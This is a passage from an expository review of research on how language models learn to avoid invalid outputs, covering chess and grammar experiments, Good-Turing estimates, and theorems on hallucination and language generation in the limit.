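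However, some suppression did carry over. Marosi and Antal trained more models on games without any checks, then tested them on pairs of positions in check. Each pair was tested with the same two moves, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model with 9.7 million parameters preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% of the pairs, and one with 163 million did so for 78%. Models trained on all games did so for 93–97%, and a model that ignored the board would have scored zero.

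Related positions seem to be one source of this knowledge. A player may not make a move that exposes their own king to attack, even when the king is not already in check. Marosi and Antal estimated how much the other training positions helped with replies to check. Removing positions in which an otherwise legal move would expose the king reduced this contribution by 63%. Removing random groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%, close to the share of positions removed.

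Suppression did not spread to every case that a person would put under the same rule. Marosi and Antal took the 9.7-million-parameter model trained without checks and gave it 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked because knights jump over other pieces. In new knight checks, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. But in positions where the only legal reply was to block another piece's check, that probability fell from 39% to 35%. Giving the model the same number of ordinary moves instead produced the same fall, so the knight examples had not helped with blocking. Examples of blocking raised the probability in these positions to 89%.

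The opposite error is also possible. Marosi and Antal trained another model on SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters. In SMILES, a digit marks where a ring of atoms opens, and the same digit marks where it closes. They excluded the closing digits from the loss. At places where a ring should close, the trained model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.04% and usually continued with another atom. Presumably the model had learned from the other positions that a digit rarely comes next, and applied this where the digit was correct. Restoring the closing digits to the loss raised the probability to 36% in two training steps.

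In both cases, the model quickly learned the right behaviour once training included the missing context. After a million tokens of this training, the 64-million-parameter chess model had moved a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check. That is 0.9% of the tokens a new model needed to learn the skill. General training had prepared the network to separate moves that answer a check from moves that ignore it, but the loss in that context made it do so.

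### Verbs and the forms they never take

Natural language has no complete set of rules to check against, but linguists have studied many of its gaps. English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting". They accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", although most have probably never heard "defenestrate" in the passive. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) uses these verbs to introduce Baker's paradox, the puzzle of how learners distinguish ungrammatical forms from acceptable ones they happen not to have heard.

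Linguists have proposed two ways in which absence could count against a form. Under entrenchment, every use of a verb counts against the forms it never takes, so each active use of "lasted" is evidence against the passive. Under preemption, the evidence comes from hearing a competing form with the same meaning. "Mom made the baby laugh" would be evidence against "Mom laughed the baby", because the speaker chose the first when the second would have meant the same thing. Preemption therefore counts only the occasions on which the missing form could have occurred.

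Leong and Linzen first trained a language model on 100 million words of English, about as much as a person hears while growing up. Its judgments of which verbs allow the passive correlated strongly with those of English speakers (r = 0.9). They then edited the training text and trained new models. In one experiment, they made the passive of an ordinary verb much rarer. In another, they took a verb that resists the passive and gave it the subjects and objects of a verb that allows it. They also added an invented verb that occurred only in the active, and varied how often it occurred and with which words.

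The results supported entrenchment, since verbs that were frequent in the active without a matching number of passives were less acceptable in the passive. Verbs were also more acceptable in the passive if their contexts suggested an action that changes the object, as with "drop" but not "last". The two effects were independent and together explained only part of the difference between verbs. Absence therefore provided some negative evidence, but resemblance to other verbs also affected what the model accepted.

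### Evidence that competing forms suppress unseen ones

In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that preemption explains most of what language models know about such gaps. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested 14 models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters on 120 combinations of a verb and a construction. Eighty of them concerned sentences about giving, such as these:

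- She donated the paintings to the museum.
- She donated the museum the paintings.

The first form is normal for "donate" and the second is odd, although "She gave the museum the paintings" is fine. For each pair, Guo and colleagues measured the surprisal (average loss per word, in bits) of both sentences, then subtracted the usual form's surprisal from the unusual form's.

For LLaMA-2 7B, the average difference was 2.41 bits per word for verbs that strongly favour one form, 1.12 for verbs with a weaker preference and 0.33 for verbs that use both forms freely. In an eight-word sentence, 2.41 bits per word makes the usual form over 600,000 times as probable as the other, while 0.33 bits makes it only about six times as probable. The differences correlated with human preferences for 80 verbs (r = 0.79). The order was the same in all 14 models, and the difference for verbs that strongly favour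 one form grew from 1.53 bits in the smallest GPT-2 to 2.69 in LLaMA-2 70B.

To separate preemption from entrenchment, Guo and colleagues compared 20 verbs that have one dominant competing form with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. In LLaMA-2 7B, the average difference was 2.36 bits for verbs with a dominant competitor and 0.91 bits for the others. If only a verb's total frequency mattered, the two averages should have been similar.

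They also changed the frequencies directly by fine-tuning the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 5,000 sentences in each condition. Ten of the verbs had a moderate preference for one form, and another ten served as controls.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | Change in the difference between forms (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
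| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Control verbs, balanced data | +0.03 |

Every effect except the small change for the controls had the same direction in all five repetitions. Adding the usual form had a larger effect than adding the unusual one. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that established forms suppress their competitors, but they acknowledge that the difference could also come from the model's earlier training, which the usual form already dominated.

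These tests concern rare forms more than entirely absent ones. A verb counted as strongly restricted if at least 80% of its relevant uses took one form, so some of the "unusual" sentences may resemble sentences in the training data.

### Evidence that competing forms support unseen ones

Wang, Shi and Misra reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. They trained 115-million-parameter models from scratch on 26 million words of transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers, which let them control everything the models saw.

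The study used six verbs that normally take no object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". The unseen form was a sentence such as "Tommy laughed Mary", and the competing form was "Tommy made Mary laugh". A model trained on the full text correctly assigned a higher probability to the competing form for all six verbs.

For each verb, Wang, Shi and Misra then made two versions of the training text. One left out all the competing sentences with that verb. The other kept those sentences but left out the same number of the verb's other uses, so the verb was equally frequent in both. If preemption works, the model that never saw "made Mary laugh" should give "Tommy laughed Mary" a higher probability than the other model does.

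Instead, that model gave the unseen form a lower probability for most of the verbs. Training on "made Mary laugh" had apparently made "laughed Mary" more acceptable. Wang, Shi and Misra suggest that the model had learned from other verbs that the two constructions are related. Speakers say both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil", so the model may treat evidence for one construction as evidence for the other. This is like the example in which "tea" raises the probability of "cocoa", but with constructions instead of words.

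They then removed the competing construction for every verb at once, a total of 7,452 sentences, and compared the resulting models with models trained without the same number of other sentences. This time, the models that had kept the competing construction gave the unseen forms a slightly lower probability, as preemption predicts. The effect was weak, but it suggests that many verbs together can supply negative evidence that one verb can't.

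This reversal may arise because removing the construction everywhere also removes the evidence that links it to the unseen form, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a further experiment, Wang, Shi and Misra removed the competing construction only for verbs that normally take no object, and kept it for verbs such as "boil". The link could therefore survive, yet the negative effect was almost as strong as before for most of the six verbs, with "laugh" an exception.

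They also compared the probabilities of both forms before and after training batches that contained a competing sentence. The two probabilities usually rose or fell together. This supports their explanation, but the paired test sentences share a subject, a verb and an object, so anything that made those words more probable would also make both sentences more probable.

The experiment on single verbs used uneven data, with 1,295 competing sentences for "go" but only 15 for "smile". When Wang, Shi and Misra repeated it with word pieces as tokens and with the original verb endings, the effect reversed for "sneeze" and "smile". The design also compares the competing form with other uses of the verb, so a negative result could mean that the other uses are stronger negative evidence, not that the competing form is positive evidence. Comparing the results with those from text that has neutral sentences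 in place of the competing ones would distinguish these possibilities.

### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is that Guo and colleagues measured the difference in probability between two forms, while Wang, Shi and Misra measured the probability of the unseen form alone. The difference can grow simply because the usual form becomes more probable.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the usual form has a surprisal of 5 bits per word and the unusual form has 6. Fine-tuning on the usual form might lower these surprisals to 4 and 5.73. The difference would rise from 1 to 1.73, the same increase that Guo and colleagues found, even though the unusual form would also have become more probable. They report only the difference, so their results don't show whether this happened.

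Wang, Shi and Misra demonstrated the problem in their own models. "Go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption when they used the difference between the forms, but the absolute probabilities showed that the gap came from the competing form becoming more probable.

The comparison of verbs with and without a dominant competitor has a similar weakness. By definition, the first group has a usual form that accounts for at least 60% of the relevant uses, while no form exceeds 45% in the second. A model that had learned only these frequencies would give the usual form a higher probability in the first group, so the difference between usual and unusual forms would be larger there even if the unusual forms were equally unlikely in both groups.

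The difference is the better measure for predicting which of two ways of saying something a speaker will choose. But off-support mass depends on the absolute probability of the bad form, so the measure used by Wang, Shi and Misra is better for testing whether training supplies negative evidence against that form. Their measure averages over every word in the sentence, though, including the probability of "laugh" after "Tommy". The probability of an object immediately after "laugh" would be more precise.

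The two groups also studied different stages of learning. GPT-2 had already learned to disfavour the unusual forms before Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it, so their intervention shows how the preference responds to new data, not how it first arose. The models in their other tests were also trained on far more text than Wang, Shi and Misra's models, and the largest had about 600 times as many parameters. Real preemption might need more data or a better grasp of meaning than 26 million words of conversation can provide. The difference in verbs probably matters less, because Guo and colleagues also tested "laugh", "cry", "sleep" and "sneeze", though not in the fine-tuning experiment.

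### Evidence from other constructions

Other experiments confirm that the probability a model assigns to an unseen form depends heavily on sentences that don't contain it. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two forms as Guo and colleagues, "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog". English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, and a small model trained on 88 million words learned this preference.

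The preference weakened when Yao and colleagues balanced the two forms in the training text, and disappeared when they swapped every example into the other form. But it still emerged when they removed every sentence in either form, along with every other sentence that had two phrases of this kind after the verb, so the model preferred one form without having seen either.

The preference for putting short phrases first came at least partly from the rest of the language, which tends to follow the same order. The preference gradually faded as Yao and colleagues reordered the whole training text to put long phrases first more often.

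*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks on grammatical rules for which children hear little or no direct evidence. For example, English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "When do you want to laugh?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?". Networks trained on only 10 million words distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than chance, but they improved less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew.

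Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for the sentences responsible with a newer method, influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a given training sentence had more or less weight. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training text. They then trained new models without those sentences.

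Removing the sentences selected as influential for a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the sentences selected for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did, but were typically 4.7 times as likely to match parts of the relevant grammatical structure. Suppression and support both seem to carry over mainly to sentences with similar grammatical structure.

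This method has the same limitation as the difference between two forms. Dai and colleagues count a model as correct if it gives the good sentence in a pair a higher probability than the bad one. An influential sentence could produce this result by raising the good sentence's probability, lowering the bad one's, or raising both but the good one's more.

### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

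A decisive test would measure the absolute probability of an unseen form while changing one source of evidence at a time. Researchers could follow Leong and Linzen and add to the training text an invented verb that no model had seen before. The verb would occur only without an object. One version of the text would also include it in the competing form, as in "Tommy made Mary blick". A second version would replace those sentences with neutral ones that lack the verb, and a third would replace them with other uses of the verb.

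The number of competing sentences would range from about ten to several thousand, since 15 examples may be too few to detect an effect. In half of the training texts, the researchers would also remove every verb that occurs in both constructions, such as "boil". After training each model from scratch, they would measure the probability it assigns to an object immediately after the invented verb.

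If the competing form provides negative evidence, this probability should be lower with the competing sentences than with the neutral ones. If it provides positive evidence through the link between constructions, the probability should be higher, but only in texts that still contain verbs such as "boil". Repeating the experiment with models from 100 million to several billion parameters would show whether the result depends on model size.

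A version requiring less compute would test single training steps. Researchers would update one copy of a saved model once on a competing sentence, and another copy once on a different use of the same verb. They would repeat both updates with only the output vectors free to change, and again with only the layers beneath them free. Comparing the results would show how much of any suppression comes from the output vectors and how much the shared layers add or cancel.

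## Whether absence can separate invalid outputs from valid ones not yet seen

A learner that treated every absence as proof of invalidity would never produce "gravel", but it would also never produce "cocoa" and could only repeat its training data. To produce anything new, it has to decide how much probability to give unseen outputs in total and how to divide that total among them. The counts in a random sample give a good estimate of the total but don't help divide it, because "cocoa" and "gravel" both have a count of zero.

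### How much probability the unseen outputs deserve

The missing mass is the true probability that the next sample will be an output not yet in the data. Alan Turing devised a simple estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

missing mass ≈ (number of outputs that occur exactly once) / (sample size)

Suppose a sample contains 10,000 statements of fact, and 2,000 of these facts occur exactly once. The estimate is then that about 20% of future draws will be facts missing from the sample.

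This works because any statement in the sample can be treated as a new draw and checked against the other 9,999. Its fact is missing from them only if it occurred once in the sample, which is true of 2,000 of the 10,000 statements. The next draw is compared with a sample of almost the same size, so its chance of being new is also about 20%. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite proofs that the estimate works for any distribution, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, or about one percentage point here.

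The rule of three puts the probability of any particular fact absent from the same sample below about 0.03%. Absence is therefore good evidence that each unseen fact is rare, even though the unseen facts together account for a fifth of what the source produces.

### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

In Kalai and Vempala's sense, a model is calibrated if, among all the statements to which it gives the same probability, the true probabilities average to that figure. Individual true probabilities can differ from it, so a calibrated model can give a true statement and a false one equal probability.

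A model that only repeated the 10,000 sampled statements would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated, because it would assign zero probability to a group of statements whose actual probability is 20%. A calibrated model normally assigns that group about 20%. If nothing in the data distinguishes the true statements in the group from the false ones, most of that probability goes to the false ones, because there are far more of them.

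Kalai and Vempala turned this into a theorem. They assume the training documents are independent samples, each containing at most one statement of fact, and all these statements are true. They count a statement as false if the source never produces it, so the model's rate of falsehoods is the total probability it assigns to such statements. The facts must also be arbitrary, like what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Given the training data, every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability.

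Let R be the number of plausible falsehoods for each fact. With probability at least 1 − δ, any learning method then produces a model for which

rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 3/(δ × R) − √(6 × log(6/δ) / n)

For the sample above, assuming a million falsehoods per fact, δ = 5% and perfect calibration, the bound is 14.6%. It rises to 19.5% with a million documents and the same share of facts seen once.

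The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the facts are arbitrary, so no pattern in the data can favour one unseen statement over another. Under this assumption, the theorem gives a lower bound on how often a calibrated model generates false statements.

Likelihood training tends to produce calibration, for a reason that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains in a few lines. Take every output whose probability exceeds some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the expected loss is

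model's total probability for the group − the group's true probability

This has the same form as the softmax gradient on a single logit. If the slope isn't zero, changing s slightly would lower the loss, so training will usually remove the discrepancy if the model is flexible enough to make that change. The argument is about the loss on the source itself, so it applies better to training on fresh text than to many passes over a small training set.

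Developers can also give up calibration on purpose. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that concentrating a model's probability on facts it has learned well reduced hallucination. However, true statements the model has not seen lose probability along with falsehoods.

### Generating is at least as hard as recognising

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reaches a similar bound by comparing a language model to a classifier, and this version covers errors of any kind. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid outputs drawn from the source, and the other half are drawn evenly from a list of E possible errors. The model "accepts" an item if it gives that item a probability above 1/E. If there are V valid outputs, then

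model's error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − calibration error

The calibration error is the gap between the model's total probability for the outputs it accepts and their true total.

The proof links each kind of mistake on the test to misplaced probability. If the model accepts a tenth of the possible errors, each of these has a probability above 1/E, so together they have more than 10%. If it rejects valid outputs that make up 20% of the source, a calibrated model still gives 20% of its probability to rejected outputs. The valid ones have a probability of at most 1/E each, or V/E in total, so the rest of the 20% must be on errors. Each half of the test contributes half of the score, which explains the factor of 2.

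Birthdays illustrate the case with no pattern to learn. Each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. For N training examples, the paper proves that with 99% probability

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × log N)/√N − calibration error

If 20% of facts are seen once, the lower bound on a perfectly calibrated model's error rate is 18.0% with 100 million examples. With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most 20.1% with 100 million examples, so the share of facts seen once is close to the lowest error rate that calibration allows.

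Explicit negative evidence would hardly help with such arbitrary facts, because labelling a statement as false rules out only that statement. Learning that one person was not born on 3 May gives no information about when anyone else was born.

### Falsehoods without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026) ask in *Innovation* whether a model could avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to outputs outside its training data. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that facts are scarce, with at most K in the source, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They do not need the further assumption that unseen statements have the same expected probability.

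If U statements are unseen, each is true with a probability of at most K/U. The model has no guide to which ones are true, so on average no more than that fraction of its innovation rate can go to truths. With probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of falsehoods ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ × U))

With 1,000 facts, a million unseen statements and δ at 5%, at least 98% of the probability on unseen statements goes to falsehoods. If the innovation rate is 20%, the model therefore produces falsehoods at least 19.6% of the time, regardless of its calibration or the size of its training set.

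A model that spreads probability widely over unseen statements gives most of it to false ones, because they far outnumber true ones. Concentrating the probability on a single unseen statement doesn't help, because that statement is almost certainly false too.

Das and Srivastava tested the relationship between novelty and invalidity with n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges did not accept as reviews. However, n-gram models generate poor text, so most of their new output is bad.

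In the Othello experiment of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the best model almost never chose an illegal move in games it had not seen. The rules of Othello make some unseen continuations far more likely to be valid than others, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

### Producing valid strings without knowing the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a learner can succeed if it only has to produce new strings from the true language, rather than name the language as Gold had required. They kept Gold's setting, in which positive examples can arrive in any order, and gave the learner a list of candidate languages, each with infinitely many strings. The learner produces a new string at each step, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the true language.

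"Language Generation in the Limit" proves that one method can eventually generate only new, valid strings for any countable list of infinite candidate languages, meaning a list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose one candidate contains all strings and the other contains only strings of even length. If every example so far has even length, the learner can't be sure which language is the true one, but another string of even length is valid in both.

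In general, the learner keeps the candidate languages that contain every example so far and selects a chain of them, each contained in the one before. It always produces a string from the smallest language in the chain. The true language eventually enters the chain and stays there, and from then on the smallest language is either the true language or a subset of it.

This method avoids "gravel" by generating only from the smallest plausible candidate, which may exclude "cocoa" too. In the simple case, it would produce no string of odd length until one appeared among the examples. As examples accumulate, the chain can keep growing, and the learner may draw from an increasingly sparse part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth.

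### When full breadth is impossible

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that a learner can eventually produce everything in the language and nothing outside it only for lists of candidate languages from which it could also identify the language. Such lists satisfy Dana Angluin's condition that every candidate contains a finite set of strings that no smaller candidate within it contains in full. Once all those strings have appeared, no smaller candidate within it can explain why other strings have not.

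The condition fails for a list in which one candidate contains all the positive whole numbers and each of the others leaves out a single number. If 7 has not appeared in a million examples, it may be invalid, like "gravel", or valid but not yet seen, like "cocoa". More examples can settle whether 7 is valid only if it appears, and there will always be some other number that hasn't appeared yet.

The learner can still come close by producing every number except the smallest one it has not seen. If 7 is invalid, it becomes the smallest unseen number once 1 to 6 have appeared, and the learner is right from then on. If every number is valid, the learner always leaves out one valid number.

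Kalavasis and colleagues say a learner achieves approximate breadth if it makes no lasting errors and misses only finitely many valid strings. Approximate breadth requires a weaker form of Angluin's condition. Even the regular languages, a simple class that finite-state machines can recognise, don't meet it. The table gives the condition that a countable list must meet for each combination of errors and omissions.

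| Valid strings produced | No invalid strings | Finitely many invalid strings | Infinitely many invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Angluin's condition | Weaker condition | None |
| All but finitely many | Weaker condition | Weaker condition | None |
| Infinitely many, perhaps missing infinitely many | None | None | None |

The obstacle remains when the examples are drawn at random. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, uses independent draws from a fixed distribution and finds the same barrier for a broad class of generators that includes next-token models. This is consistent with the finding that absence from a random sample is informative. Absence can show only that 7 is rare, perhaps produced once in a trillion draws, whereas full breadth without errors requires the learner to know whether its probability is exactly zero.

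For the same reason, these results are hard to apply to an ordinary softmax model, which gives every string a positive probability. Such a model belongs in the top right cell of the table, where a learner can succeed by producing every possible string. The results are easier to apply once truncation has set some probabilities to zero, but they still don't account for how probable each error is.

The conflict is also less severe if the learner needs to cover only a share of the language. This share is the fraction of the true language's strings, listed in a fixed order, that the learner ever produces. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proved that a learner can cover a positive share of any language on a countable list and eventually stop making errors. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) showed that the guaranteed share can be as high as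 one half. No method can guarantee more, because repeated examples don't count toward the share, and in the worst case the examples make up the other half.

An average can hide long gaps, such as a whole family of valid outputs that the learner never produces. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore requires coverage in every sufficiently long stretch of the list, which brings back the tension between validity and breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, found that the best achievable coverage by this measure can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the language. A learner that does as well as possible on one language may have to do worse on another.

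### What negative examples restore

If the learner also sees strings marked as invalid, it can achieve full breadth without lasting errors for every countable list of candidate languages. *On the Limits of Language Generation* derives this from a result of Gold's. The learner picks the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far. Any wrong candidate either contains an invalid string or lacks a valid one, and the label on that string eventually eliminates it. Only finitely many candidates come before the true language, so the learner reaches it and stays there.

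In the example with numbers, labelling 7 as valid or invalid would immediately settle the question, which its absence from the data never could, however much data there was. With randomly drawn labelled examples, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate that depends on their source.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a result from *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025): a detector that learns only from correct examples cannot reliably detect another model's hallucinations in general, but one that also learns from labelled errors can.

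*Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) proved that a learner allowed to ask unlimited questions about whether particular strings are valid can handle some collections of languages that no learner can handle from positive examples alone. These collections are all uncountable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method already handles the countable ones.

The guarantee for labelled examples assumes that the strings that distinguish the candidates will eventually be labelled. Human feedback covers a tiny fraction of possible outputs, so developers can't use the theorem to work out how much feedback they need. But the theorem does show that explicit negative examples can supply information that no number of positive examples can.

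Another possible concession is to tolerate errors forever, as long as their rate stays below a fixed limit. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proved that this allows learners to handle more uncountable lists, even if the error rate approaches zero over time.

For every error rate above zero and every breadth up to one half, there is a list of languages on which a learner can achieve exactly that combination but cannot reduce its errors by giving up breadth or gain breadth by making more errors. The theorem leaves open whether other lists permit such a trade. Uncountable lists must include languages that no computer program could define, which limits what these results imply about real models.

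### Which outputs each argument fits

Kalai and Vempala's bounds apply to arbitrary facts that tend to appear only once in the training set, such as the birthdays of obscure people. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to err on systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, or on facts that appear many times. They expect most published articles to be cited repeatedly, so few references should occur only once. The well-known tendency of language models to invent references may therefore have another cause, such as limited capacity.

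A more general version of their theorem covers patterns that make some unseen statements up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. This weakens the bound by multiplying the term 3/(δ × R) by r. With a million falsehoods per fact and δ at 5%, that term reaches 20% when r is about 3,300. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer guarantees any falsehoods in the example with 20% of facts seen once. A model that has learned that drinks follow "a cup of" could easily favour "cocoa" over an average word by that factor.

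Even for arbitrary facts, a model can decline to answer. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should spread its probability over 365 dates, with about 0.3% on each, and that even spread is a recognisable sign of ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. This is consistent with the theorem because such a system would not be calibrated to ordinary text. The paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

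As Goldberg argued, demonstrations alone do not teach a model when to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that tests set a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and give zero for abstaining. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

Abstaining also discards valid answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time, and found that reducing its errors to 5% by abstaining meant losing 52% of its valid answers. This is the same kind of loss as suppressing "cocoa" along with "gravel". *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input, and therefore studies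 how much a system can still cover.

Many sentences contain both rule-governed and arbitrary parts. A model can learn from other people's birthdays that "31 June" never follows "Her birthday is", and apply this to someone it has never encountered, but those examples give it no reason to favour 14 March over 15 March for her. Similarly, if "gravel" is absent after many similar phrases about a cup, a model can learn that it is the wrong kind of word there, while "cocoa" remains possible. But "cocoa" may be good English and still be the wrong answer to what one woman drank on a particular morning.
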